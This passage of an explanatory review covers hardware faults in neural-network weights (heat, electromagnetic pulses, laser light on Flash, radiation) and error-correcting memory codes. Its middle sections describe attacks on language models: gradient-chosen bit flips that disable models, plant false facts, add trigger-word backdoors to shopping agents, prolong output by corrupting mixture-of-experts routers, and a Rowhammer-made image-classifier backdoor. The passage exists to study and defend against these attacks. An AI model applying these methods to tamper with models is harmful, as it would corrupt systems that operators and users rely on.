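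However, the values that the pulse happened to write also reduced the harm to the integer models. In the paper's printed FP32 example, the pulse turned whole runs of bytes into 11111110 rather than flipping bits independently. Four such bytes make an FP32 weight of about −1.7 × 10^38, but in INT8 they are four weights of −2 steps each, an ordinary value close to zero. Breier and colleagues write that bytes like these push an integer weight to its maximum, but in two's complement, 11111111 is −1 and 11111110 is −2. A disturbance that flipped mainly the top bits would probably do more harm to integer models than this pulse did.

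The experiment is good evidence that floating-point weights are more fragile than integer weights, which also follows from how the formats work. It is weaker evidence of how much damage an INT8 model can take. Floating-point failures are easier to detect, though. After the pulse, a piece with a million FP32 weights contained about 13,000 NaNs, which a simple software test would find, whereas damaged integer weights all look like valid numbers.

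### The same addresses every time

The pulse corrupted the memory in a repeating pattern, mostly in the first 2 MB of addresses. A pulse repeated at the same position damaged the same addresses, even on later days and after the team had switched the chip off and on. Breier and colleagues conclude that the pulse interferes with how the memory controller transfers data in bursts. This would explain the long runs of identical bytes, which independent failures of single cells would be unlikely to produce.

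If that explanation is right, the pattern depends on the hardware design and on where each weight is stored, whereas in Rowhammer it depends on weak cells that differ from chip to chip. Two devices of the same design, with the same model at the same addresses, might get the same wrong weights from similar pulses, so comparing their weights would show no difference. The team tested only one memory chip, so this is still a conjecture.

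### Pulses on a complete device

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, tested a complete commercial device, a USB stick with a processor for running neural networks, whereas the SRAM chip only stored the weights. They loaded ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or VGG-11 onto the stick, with undamaged accuracies of 71 to 78%, and applied one pulse per trial. Half of the pulses came about a second after the stick began classifying pictures, and half about a second before, while it was idle. They ran 256 trials for each model and timing, or 1,536 in total.

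| Model | Time of pulse | Unchanged | Small change | Collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During work | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | During work | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | During work | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | While idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

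A device failure is easy to notice because the stick stops responding or reports an error. After a collapse, the stick keeps returning answers as usual, but fewer than 5% are correct. Accuracy stayed this low until the team reloaded the model, which restored it in every case.

Checking the weights when they are loaded is not enough, because the collapses after idle pulses show that damage can happen later. Checking them later is difficult on this device because its software cannot read them back. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly having the model classify a test picture with a known answer, and reloading the model if its answer changes.

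The researchers can't tell whether the pulses damaged the weights, the program that processes them or settings that the stick stores when it loads a model. They recorded the full output for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12, the model gave the same answer for every picture, and some output values hit the limits of the number format. In the other 10, the output values were of normal size and the model still used about 350 different labels, compared with 640 when undamaged. About 23% of its answers in these cases matched those of the intact model.

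In the 12 cases with a single answer, that answer varied from one collapse to the next, although the pulse settings were the same. In the SRAM chip, by contrast, the same addresses failed every time. The answers possibly varied because the stick was calculating during these pulses and the team could control their timing only to within milliseconds, so each pulse may have hit a different step of the calculation. Similar pulses might therefore cause different errors in two sticks, but the researchers had only one.

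The high rates apply to a spot that the team chose because it had often seen faults there. In a separate search with pulses on the idle device, only three of 2,750 random positions produced a clear collapse. The researchers also did not run an equally long series without pulses, although two sessions on different days gave almost identical results. The rates therefore do not predict how often electrical interference causes such faults in normal use.

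### Laser light on Flash memory

Many microcontrollers keep their weights in Flash memory and read them from there during computation. A Flash cell is a transistor with an extra, insulated gate, called a floating gate, whose charge represents the bit. The chip measures the current through the transistor and reads the bit as 1 if the current is above a reference level.

Laser light frees electrons in silicon, which creates an additional current. If a laser pulse hits a Flash cell holding a 0 while the chip is reading it, the total current can exceed the reference, and the chip reads a 1. The charge on the floating gate does not change, so the fault is transient. The laser cannot turn a 1 into a 0 this way, because it only adds current.

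In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) used this effect to alter the weights of neural networks on a 32-bit microcontroller. This was the first physical demonstration on this class of device. Earlier laser experiments on an 8-bit microcontroller had made the processor skip instructions but did not change the weights.

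The microcontroller reads 32 bits, or four INT8 weights, at a time. The cells for one bit position share a wire that runs through many words, so a laser at a fixed position affects the same bit in every word. It can reach one weight in each group of four, and the team chose which of these weights to alter by firing the laser only when the chip read them. With a second laser spot, the team could reach half of the weights.

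The laser does the most damage when it targets the top bit, which is 0 in positive weights and 1 in negative ones. The laser sets this bit to 1, which makes positive weights negative and leaves negative weights unchanged.

The first complete network had one hidden layer of four neurons and sorted iris flowers into three species from four measurements. Without the laser, it was right 96% of the time. With the laser on a top bit, five wrong bits reduced its accuracy to 30%, about the same as guessing.

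The second network recognised handwritten digits with 620 weights, or 4,960 bits, and was 92% accurate. This time, the team used a simulation to find the weights where a fault would do the most harm, and fired the laser only at those. Five wrong bits lowered the accuracy to 39% and ten lowered it to 25%. Further faults did not change the accuracy. The measured accuracies closely followed the simulated ones, so the laser was precise enough to cause the planned faults.

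These few bits did more harm than the two million or more that an electromagnetic pulse changed in the middle of the INT8 version of VGG-11, partly because Dumont and colleagues chose the bits and partly because their networks were so small. Each weight matters much more in a network with 620 weights than in one with over 100 million.

The experiment tested security under conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers knew the whole model, milled away the chip's package to expose the silicon and added a signal to the program to trigger the laser. A real attacker would have to find the right moment without that signal. For larger microcontrollers, the researchers expect the main difficulty to be working out how the Flash memory is organised.

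A laser fault at read time is also hard to detect afterwards. If the device later computes a fingerprint of the weights in Flash, the result is correct because the stored bits never changed. The check can find the fault only if it covers the values the processor used.

Laser light can also change the charge on the floating gate. The wrong bit then stays in Flash memory when the power is off, so a restart loads the same damaged weight. A fingerprint computed later can detect the fault, but repairing it requires a correct copy of the weights from elsewhere.

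### Particles and radiation dose

A single particle of radiation can flip a bit as it passes through a chip. A charged particle, such as a proton, leaves a trail of free charge in the silicon. Neutrons have no charge, but they can hit an atomic nucleus and produce charged fragments that do the same. If enough charge collects in a memory cell, the bit flips and stays wrong until new data overwrites it. If it collects in the processor's logic, it can change the result of a calculation.

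Radiation also damages a chip gradually, because charge builds up in its insulating layers. Engineers measure the total dose in rad, a unit of absorbed energy. Overwriting the data doesn't repair this damage.

On the ground, the main natural source of radiation-induced errors is cosmic rays, which produce showers of neutrons and other particles in the atmosphere. These errors are so rare that researchers use particle beams to produce enough of them to study. The neutron experiments in *Demystifying GPU Reliability* correspond to more than 13 million years of natural exposure for one device.

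*Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* describes neutron tests of the HBM2 memory on a data-centre GPU. Some particles caused errors in several bits at once. These bits tended to lie close together, which the researchers attribute to the memory's internal structure. SECDED codes can correct only one wrong bit in a block, so the researchers used the error patterns to design stronger codes. The intense beam also damaged some cells, which then failed intermittently. Because the test itself causes these errors, researchers have to remove them from the results before estimating natural error rates.

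The number format of the weights also affects how a network responds to radiation. Breier and colleagues cite a radiation experiment by Libano and colleagues on a small digit-recognition network in a programmable chip. A version with one-bit weights was about 39% less sensitive to radiation than one with FP32 weights, probably because it had fewer bits to hit. But the share of its faults that led to a wrong answer was about 12% higher.

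### Google's proton test of TPUs

Radiation is much stronger in orbit, where some companies want to put data centres. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, tested Google's Trillium TPU, an AI processor, in a proton beam that covered the whole package, including the processor and its HBM. They estimate a dose of 150 rad per year for a shielded satellite in the planned low orbit, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

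The chips tolerated the total dose well. The HBM was the most sensitive part, and its stress tests began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, almost three times the mission dose. All other tests still ran correctly on a chip that had received 15,000 rad.

Single particles caused errors much sooner. While the chips ran a transformer, the type of network behind language models, silent data corruption occurred about once per 14 to 20 rad, depending on the workload. The team traced most of it to the processor's logic and on-chip SRAM. The HBM had an uncorrectable error about once per 44 rad, but its error-correcting code reported these errors.

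At a dose of 150 rad per year, each chip would have about nine silent errors and three or four uncorrectable HBM errors annually. For a chip that answers one request per second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate roughly one silent error per three million requests. They consider this rate probably acceptable for inference but do not determine its effect on training. A training run on 1,000 such chips would have a silent error about once an hour, and an error that enters the shared weight update would reach every replica.

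Most silent errors in the proton beam came from the processor rather than the protected memory, as they did in ByteDance's data centres on the ground. The test provides little information about how often single bits flip in the HBM, because the memory corrects these errors itself and reports them only above a threshold that the manufacturer sets. The team used only protons, while heavier cosmic-ray particles also hit chips in orbit.

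According to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026), the commercial hardware in small satellites typically has no memory error correction, so a flipped weight would go unnoticed. The paper also warns that stacked memory makes one event more likely to flip several bits near each other.

A single particle normally affects only one chip, at a random place. Replicas on separate chips are therefore unlikely to get the same flip from radiation, even if a solar storm raises the error rate for all of them.

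### Comparison of the four disturbances

| Disturbance | Precision | Persistence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Low: the weakest cells in the heated area fail | Until new data overwrites the wrong bits | Direct heating of the memory, or a cooling failure |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Low for single bits: one pulse changed about two million, though at repeatable addresses | Until new data overwrites the wrong bits; on the inference stick, until a reload | A coil close to the chip; the package can stay closed |
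| Laser light on Flash | High: one bit position, or two adjacent ones, at a chosen moment | A single read, or permanently if the stored charge changes | An opened package and control over position and timing |
| Radiation | None: particles strike at random, sometimes flipping several neighbouring bits | Until new data overwrites the wrong bits; damage from a high dose can be permanent | None for natural radiation; a particle beam for tests |

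## From a flipped bit to changed behaviour

Most random flips in a large network change nothing a user would notice, but one well-chosen flip can disable a language model. The effect depends on the bit's position in the number, the values the weight multiplies, and how the error propagates through the rest of the network.

### How an error spreads

Each output of a layer is a sum of products, y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d, where the w's are weights and the x's are activations, the values from the previous layer. If a flip changes the weight w_j by Δ, the output changes by x_jΔ, so the same flip has a larger effect when the activation x_j is large in magnitude.

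Some activations are much larger than the rest. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) examined OPT-125M, a small language model with INT8 weights. In one layer, most activations were between about −0.2 and 0.2, but one position in the vector regularly reached about 6. An error in a weight that multiplies this position changes the output about thirty times as much as the same error in a weight that multiplies an activation of 0.2. If the FP16 weight from the earlier example changes from 0.02 to 1,311, the output is wrong by 262 with an activation of 0.2 and by almost 7,900 with an activation of 6.

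The transformers behind language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of similar blocks. Each block adds its result to a running vector for each token. Later blocks add only values of ordinary size, so a huge error in this vector tends to stay there. Before each main step, the model also normalises the vector. A common method divides every entry by the root mean square of all d entries:

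x_i → x_i / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

If one entry M is far larger than the others, the divisor is about |M|/√d. With d = 4,096 and M = 7,900, the huge entry becomes 64 and an entry of 1 becomes 0.008. Normalisation therefore shrinks the error to a moderate size but almost erases the rest of the vector.

BF16 allows much larger errors. The square of any entry above about 1.8 × 10^19 exceeds the FP32 range and becomes infinity. Dividing by infinity then turns every finite entry into zero, and the model may give the same output whatever the prompt. If the entry is itself infinite, dividing it by infinity gives NaN.

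A large error also disrupts attention, the step in which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. The model computes a score s_i for each of these tokens and gives it the share e^(s_i) / Σe^(s_j). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If an error raises the last score from 0 to 20, that token's share rises to almost 100% and the others contribute almost nothing. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports extreme scores of this kind after simulated flips in the inputs of GPU calculations. Flips in the top exponent bit produced NaN in almost all the GPU functions tested.

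Smaller errors can fade as they pass through later blocks. Huang and colleagues flipped the same bit position in different blocks of Phi-3.5-mini, which has 32 blocks, while the model produced its first output token. Accuracy on the ARC science questions stayed between 81.3 and 82.2% for flips in the first 29 blocks and fell to between 80.2 and 80.4% for flips in the last three, where few later steps remain to dilute the error. Within a block, the layer that compresses a long vector into a shorter one was the most sensitive, and the layer that expands the vector was the most resilient.

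### How many bits are harmful

Only the top exponent bit can make an ordinary 16-bit weight enormous, so a first estimate is that one in sixteen bit flips, or about 6%, is harmful. The true share in FP16 should be somewhat lower, because flipping that bit in a tiny weight of 0.0001 raises it to only about 7, and because some weights play no part in a given answer.

The random-flip trials by Huang and colleagues provide a rough check on the estimate. One flip in a stored FP16 weight lowered the average accuracy of their three models from 76.3 to 74.9% on ARC and from 61.2 to 59.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. If a harmful flip reduces the model to guessing, about 3% of the trials were harmful on each test. The figure is about 10% for the HumanEval programming problems, where answers are long and an error has more chances to matter. These figures lie on either side of the estimate,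 but they are indirect. The trials picked a component of the network at random, so small components probably received more flips per weight than large ones.

The team's results for intermediate values also suggest that flips in the top exponent bit cause most of the damage. Flipping that bit lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 84.0% to 62.8%. One random flip in sixteen hits that bit, so the average loss would be 1.3 points if all other flips were harmless, which matches the measured loss for random flips.

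INT8 weights tolerate bit flips far better. In each of 500 simulated trials on OPT-125M, Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of the weight bits in the model's main layers, or roughly 200,000 of 680 million. Only 26 trials (5.2%) ended in collapse, which they defined as a perplexity above 100. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect score is 1.) They examined some of these collapses and found single bits that could reproduce the failure alone. If a single bit caused each collapse, these layers contain about 180 such bits, or one in four million.

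That share counts only total collapse, while the FP16 figures count any lost answers, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Huang and colleagues likewise found that quantised integers recovered best from flips, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. The integer models also fared better under electromagnetic pulses.

### Choosing the bits

An attacker who can choose the bits doesn't depend on these odds. The choice is an optimisation problem:

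maximise L(w′) subject to H(w, w′) ≤ k

Here w is the original string of weight bits and w′ is the altered one. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. H is the number of positions where the two strings differ, and k is the largest number of flips the attacker can make. For a targeted attack, L instead rewards the attacker's chosen answer and penalises changes to other answers.

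Testing every bit would take too long. The language model Qwen3-14B has 14.8 billion weights, or about 237 billion bits in a 16-bit format, and each test means running the model. Gradients provide a shortcut. The gradient g of a weight is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and training software can compute the gradients of all weights in one backward pass through the network. For a small change Δ,

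L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gΔ

The number format determines Δ for every possible flip, so gΔ estimates the damage from each one without testing it. For a single token, the gradient of w_j equals x_j times the sensitivity of the loss to the output y, so weights that multiply large activations tend to have large gradients.

Two papers from 2019 established this line of research. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues studied the damage from single bit flips, and Rakin, He and Fan used gradients to choose a sequence of flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) recounts the best-known result of the gradient method, in which 13 flips reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%.

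The gradient predicts a flip's effect only roughly, because a flip often changes a weight too much for the approximation to hold. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took the 64 top-ranked bits from each of five published selection methods and simulated each flip separately in INT8 weights, although most of the methods were designed to choose groups of flips. On Llama-2-7B, 60 of the 64 bits from the 2019 gradient method lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of its original value. On Mistral-7B, 44 of the bits from the same method each removed at least half of the accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, only five bits from all the methods lowered accuracy by a tenth or more, and all five came from the gradient method.

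Since large activations amplify the damage, one defence is to spread them out. Liu and Chen multiply the activations X by a rotation matrix Q and the weights W by its inverse, which leaves the product unchanged in exact arithmetic: XW = (XQ)(QᵀW). If the rotation spreads an isolated activation of 6 evenly over the 768 positions of OPT-125M's vector, each position holds a value of magnitude 6/√768, or about 0.22, which is close to the ordinary values. With this defence, none of the tested models collapsed in 1,000 trials with random flips, and an attacker would have to change thousands of bits to reproduce a known single-bit failure. Processing a prompt took 5 to 14% longer. The defence makes flips less harmful but does not detect or repair them.

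### One flip in a language model

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) searched seven language models, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, for single bit flips that would disable them. With weights stored in BF16, a single flip in each model cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from between 53 and 77% to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores zero no longer gives valid answers. The search found between 8 and 53 bits per model that could each push accuracy below the guessing level if flipped.

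The attack accepts only flips that keep the weight within its layer's normal range, so a software check for NaN, infinity or unusually large weights would miss them. For example, it can accept a sign flip that turns 0.5 into −0.5. Flips in bits other than the top exponent bit can therefore be dangerous too, although the top exponent bit causes most of the damage from random flips.

INT8 offered only partial protection. One flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and the others took three to seven. But an INT8 model usually keeps some numbers, such as its normalisation weights, in floating point. Gemma3-12B needed five flips on MMLU when the attack could change only integers, and one when it could also change the floating-point numbers.

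The results are the best of three searches, and each run used 100 test questions. That is enough to show a fall from 70% to zero, but not to estimate how often a search succeeds.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider range of single-flip failures, including factual errors, weaker reasoning and harmful replies. It also describes a remote hardware attack that flips one bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and lowers accuracy from 73.5% to zero. However, its experimental set-up refers to "500-bit flip units", so it is unclear how many bits were flipped in some of the measurements. SBFA is stronger evidence for what one flip can do to a model, though not for how easily someone could cause that flip.

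### False answers, trigger words and endless output

A targeted attack usually takes more flips than an untargeted one because it has to change some answers while keeping the rest intact. In *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), the SBFA team tried to make three language models give false answers to two questions, with a limit of 50 flips. After three flips in BF16, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain, but it still solved 85% of the GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needed seven flips and Llama-3.1-8B needed 14.

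Less plausible answers were harder to induce. Making Qwen3-8B answer with the invented pair "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and lowered its GSM8K score to 60%. A false answer to which the model already assigns a moderate probability therefore requires less damage, and is harder for a user to recognise as a fault.

An attacker can also tie the change to a trigger, a word or pattern that activates it. Wang, Wu and colleagues simulated this in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (2026) with shopping agents, programs in which a language model searches for products and calls other software. A word such as "sneakers" in a request made the agent recommend the attacker's chosen brand. Across six models with 8-bit weights, the trigger worked in 93 to 99% of cases, while the models scored 90 to 100% on requests without it. A variant changes which shopping platform the agent uses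 but not its final recommendation, so checking only the recommendation would not reveal the attack.

In mixture-of-experts models, another weak point is the router, which selects a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Random flips in most weights are less harmful in these models because the damaged expert is often inactive. But Huang and colleagues found that even one error in the router can change the selection and severely reduce accuracy. Random flips seldom hit the router, which holds less than 0.1% of the weights, but an attacker can target it.

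The *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* alters a model's router to keep the model from ending its answers. Lin and colleagues identified experts that are especially active when a model produces the token that ends an answer. They then simulated three bit flips per expert in the router so that it would select these experts less often. With 111 flips, Mixtral's answers in a news-classification test became about 26 times as long, while its accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. Customers who pay by the token would pay for the extra text.

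"Endless" here means the model reaches a set limit, which was 1,024 tokens in these tests. The largest increase in output length, about 87,000%, occurred in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a task where the normal answer is about one token long. Its accuracy on that task also fell from 92% to 2%. The paper's headline average of 5,912% comes from switching experts off by hand, not from bit flips. With 12 flips, GPT-OSS-20B's answers grew by only 9 to 37%.

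### A backdoor made with real flips

These attacks mostly assume that any chosen bit can flip, but hammering affects only weak cells and often flips several of them at once. To work within these limits, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, first mapped the weak cells in three DDR4 modules, made by SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. They then looked for an arrangement of the model's weights in memory for which the resulting flips, including the unwanted ones, would together create a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger.

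The backdoor was meant to make an image classifier assign every picture with a trigger, a patch in the corner, to one chosen category. The team tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16, in FP32 and INT8, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. After hammering, the backdoor worked close to 90% of the time or more on all three memory modules. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%, compared with 90 to 94% before the attack. The INT8 attacks changed between 70 and 434 bits.

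The success rate overstates the effect of the flips, because the patch makes even an undamaged network misclassify pictures. With no flips, the INT8 version of ResNet-20 put 62% of the patched pictures in the chosen category, and the FP32 version put 49% there. On the Micron module, the flips raised these figures to 95% and 90%, increases of 33 and 41 percentage points.

The experiment also shows that a simulation can miss large effects of unwanted bit flips. The researchers tried OneFlip, an earlier attack designed to need just one flip, on the same modules. On the Samsung module, unwanted flips lowered ResNet-20's accuracy to 64% and the attack's success rate to 67%. An operator would notice this loss of accuracy far more easily than the one ROBBIN causes.

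All the attacks in the table assume that the attacker knows the model's structure and every weight, which is realistic for models that anyone can download.

| Attack | Models | Bits changed | How the flips were made | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA, Guo and colleagues | Seven language models | 1 in BF16 | Simulated | Any bit can flip if the weight stays in its normal range |
| Yan and colleagues | Language models in a common file format | 1, according to the paper | Reported as physical | Remote access to the victim's machine |
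| TFL, Guo and colleagues | Three language models | 3 to 14 | Probably simulated for the accuracy results | A program on the victim's machine |
| Flip-Agent, Wang and colleagues | Six language models in shopping agents | A limited number | Simulated | Knowledge of the agent's workflow |
| Groundhog, Lin and colleagues | Four mixture-of-experts models | 3 per targeted expert | Simulated | A program on the same GPU |
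| ROBBIN, Roy and colleagues | Two small image classifiers | 70 to 434 in INT8 | Physical, by Rowhammer | A map of the machine's weak cells and control over where the weights lie |

The accuracy figures in the TFL paper probably come from simulated flips. The paper describes a Rowhammer set-up with millions of flippable bits, but the test computer had only 8 GB of memory, and an eight-billion-weight model needs about 16 GB in BF16. ROBBIN therefore provides the clearest physical evidence of a targeted change. GPUHammer had already used physical flips to ruin the accuracy of larger image classifiers, but it did not make them give a chosen response.

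### Collapse, subtle loss and hidden changes

Collapse is the easiest outcome to detect. The model returns nonsense, repeats itself or gives the same answer to everything, and users soon complain. Wang and colleagues flipped single bits in Llama-2-7B and gave it multiple-choice questions. For 60 of the 64 bits chosen by one method, at least 90% of the model's answers were not one of the four options. A few test questions with known answers would expose such a fault.

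A milder fault can pass an accuracy test. At least 14 of the 64 flips that the 2019 gradient method selected for Llama-2-7B lowered the model's accuracy by less than a tenth, but made it give the same answer, usually A, to more than half of the questions. The operator could find this fault by counting how often the model gives each answer.

Some losses leave no such pattern. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated flips in the cached context of Qwen3-8B rather than in its weights, changing the sign bit or the highest mantissa bit of single values. When many requests begin with the same instructions, a server can process the instructions once and keep the intermediate results in GPU memory. A wrong value there, like a damaged weight, affects every later request that uses it.

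On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a mantissa flip changed the text of 64% of the correct responses but made only 3.8% of them wrong. Even without a flip, processing the requests in different groups made 1.5% wrong. On trivia questions, a flip made only 0.3% of the correct answers wrong. These were all on the 11% of questions that the model sometimes got wrong without a flip, so the new errors looked like its ordinary mistakes. In another test, the model had instructions to refuse medical questions. After some flips, it began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim. Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that operators should check the cached data instead of watching the outputs.

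A hidden targeted change is harder still to find by testing, because ordinary test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger or concern the planted falsehood. But the change may also lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs enough to be noticed. ROBBIN lowered the accuracy of the INT8 ResNet-20 from 90.7% to about 85.4%. A test with 1,000 labelled pictures has a standard error of about one percentage point, so it would probably detect this drop. The INT8 VGG-16 lost only about two points, and detecting that reliably would take several thousand pictures. Either test would show that something was wrong, but not that the model had a backdoor.

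The test also has to run on the copy of the model that is serving requests. ROBBIN's flips exist only in working memory, so an auditor who reloads the model from disk examines an undamaged copy.

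## Error-correcting codes in memory, and where they fail

Memory hardware can repair a single flipped bit as it reads the data, so many flips need never reach the neural network. It does this using extra bits, called check bits, stored with each block of data. Error-correcting codes need far fewer extra bits than the crudest method, which is to store every bit three times and take the majority value. Modern GPUs have 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, an overhead of 6.25%.

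### A code small enough to work by hand

The simplest check is a parity bit, which the hardware sets so that the total number of 1s is even. A single flip makes the total odd, which reveals the error but not its position. In 1950, Richard Hamming published a way to locate the flip with several overlapping parity checks. The extended version of his code protects four data bits with four check bits.

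With the positions numbered 1 to 8, the data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits go in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The hardware sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s.

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 8 | all eight |

Position 6 belongs to groups 2 and 4, and 2 + 4 = 6. Every position from 1 to 7 is the sum of its group numbers in this way, so after a single flip, the numbers of the groups with odd parity add up to the position of the wrong bit.

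Suppose the data is 1011, which puts a 1 in positions 3, 6 and 7 and a 0 in position 5. Group 1 then has two 1s, so its check bit is 0. Group 2 has three, so its check bit is 1. Group 4 has two, so its check bit is 0. These seven bits contain four 1s, so the last check bit is also 0. The memory stores 01100110.

| Flipped positions | Bits read | Odd groups among 1, 2 and 4 | Total number of 1s | Action | Data passed on |
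|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | None | 1011 |
| 6 | 01100010 | 2, 4 | Odd | Flip position 6 | 1011 |
| 3, 6 | 01000010 | 1, 4 | Even | Report an uncorrectable error | None |
| 2, 3, 6 | 00000010 | 1, 2, 4 | Odd | Flip position 7 | 0000 |

After two flips, the odd groups point to position 5, where the bit has not flipped. But the total is even, and a single flip would have made it odd, so the decoder, the circuit that checks the bits, reports an error without trying to repair it.

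After three flips, the total is odd again, as it was after one flip. The odd groups add up to 7, so the decoder flips position 7, which was correct. This increases the number of wrong data bits from two to three, but the hardware records a successful repair.

The reason is that any two valid words of this code are at least distance four apart, meaning they differ in at least four positions. A word with one flip is at distance one from the original and at least three from any other valid word, so the nearest valid word is the right one. A word with two flips can be equally far from several valid words. A word with three flips is at distance one from a wrong valid word, in this case 00000000. If position 7 had also flipped, the memory would have held 00000000, and every check would have passed.

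A code can correct every error of up to t bits and also detect every error of up to s bits (where s is at least t) if its minimum distance is at least t + s + 1. A minimum distance of 4 is therefore enough for t = 1 and s = 2. Engineers call a code with these capabilities SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection.

### How many check bits a longer block needs

Longer blocks need fewer check bits per data bit. A distance-4 code with r check bits can cover at most 2^(r−1) bits, including the check bits, so 4 data bits need 4 check bits, but 64 need only 8, 128 need 9 and 256 need 10. However, a longer block is more likely to contain two flips.

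NVIDIA has not disclosed how its GPUs use the 16 check bits for each 32 bytes of data. *Implicit Memory Tagging* (2023), by Sullivan, Ibn Ziad and colleagues at NVIDIA, assumes a single code over all 32 bytes, which leaves six more check bits than SECDED requires. The GPUThor paper, by Lin and colleagues, instead assumes two separate codes, each with 8 check bits for 16 bytes (128 bits) of data.

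That second layout, with 8 check bits for 128 data bits, cannot be full SECDED, which needs 9. DDR5 chips use the same ratio in their internal code, which *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes as correcting single errors only. With so few check bits, some double flips give the same check result as a single flip elsewhere, and the decoder then flips a correct bit.

The layout also affects how well the code detects larger errors. Sixteen check bits can give 65,536 results. Ko and colleagues calculate that a SECDED code over the whole block treats 272 of these as single flips, one for each data and check bit, and can report nearly all the others as uncorrectable. It would therefore detect about 99.6% of errors with more than two flips. By the same reasoning, a code with 8 check bits for 128 data bits treats 136 of its 256 results as single flips, so it would miscorrect about half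 of all large random errors.

### What the GPU does when it finds an error

The GPU repairs a single flip without interrupting the program and adds one to a counter that users can read. On the workstation cards that GPUThor attacked, an uncorrectable error ends every program on the GPU, and the card is unusable until someone resets it.

At the reset, the GPU also replaces the affected memory row with a spare. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* says the replacement is permanent. This is a better repair than reloading the model, which can put the correct weight back into the same weak cell. But NVIDIA (2023) allows for only eight replaced rows per bank and 512 per GPU. If a ninth row in a bank fails, the card sets a flag that can qualify it for replacement under warranty.

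Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 handle most uncorrectable errors without a reset. They end only the affected program and stop using the damaged piece of memory, and the row replacement can wait until the next maintenance. Some of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures in one bank, according to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*.

Ending only the affected program helps little when that program is a training run on thousands of GPUs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, and Ko and colleagues report that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the run 72 times, or once every 18 hours, though nobody was attacking the machines. The codes prevented the network from training on the damaged data, but the run had to restart each time.

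The caches and other SRAM on the chip are protected separately, some by SECDED and others only by parity, which cannot correct even a single flip. NVIDIA expects background radiation to cause a few uncorrectable SRAM errors over a card's life and does not regard one as a sign of faulty hardware.

Error correction on GDDR6 cards stores its check bits in ordinary memory, which leaves less room for data. When Sullivan and colleagues turned it on in an NVIDIA T4, the available memory shrank by 6.25%. On a 48 GB A6000, that would be 3 GB. HBM3 has separate storage for the check bits. Error correction also slows neural-network inference on the A6000 by up to 10%, according to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025).

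### GPUThor with error correction on

Error correction would have repaired all eight flips that Lin and colleagues found with GPUHammer in 2025, because each was the only one in its row. GPUThor causes so many flips that some occur in the same block.

GPUThor first counted these cases with error correction turned off, in four banks on each of four cards. The totals depend on the assumed block size.

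| Card | Double flips per 16-byte block | Double flips per 32-byte block | Triple flips per 16-byte block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| A4500 | 15 | 27 | 0 |
| A5000 | 306 | 621 | 2 |
| A6000 | 53 | 102 | 0 |
| All four | 387 | 782 | 2 |

The main figures of 387 double and 2 triple flips count flips within the same 16-byte block. Such cases are rare compared with single flips. Of the A6000's roughly 57,000 flips across its four banks, only 53 pairs shared a block.

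The team then turned on error correction, which they could do only on the A6000 because the cloud service hosting the other cards did not offer the setting. They hammered four banks for about a day each and found 94 uncorrectable errors in total, about one per hour, and one silent corruption. Lin and colleagues estimate one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes for the A5000, but could not test this.

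If a cloud provider takes 18 minutes to clear each error, an hourly error makes the GPU unavailable for about five and a half hours a day. The A6000 also used up the spare rows in one bank within 18 hours and set the flag for replacement.

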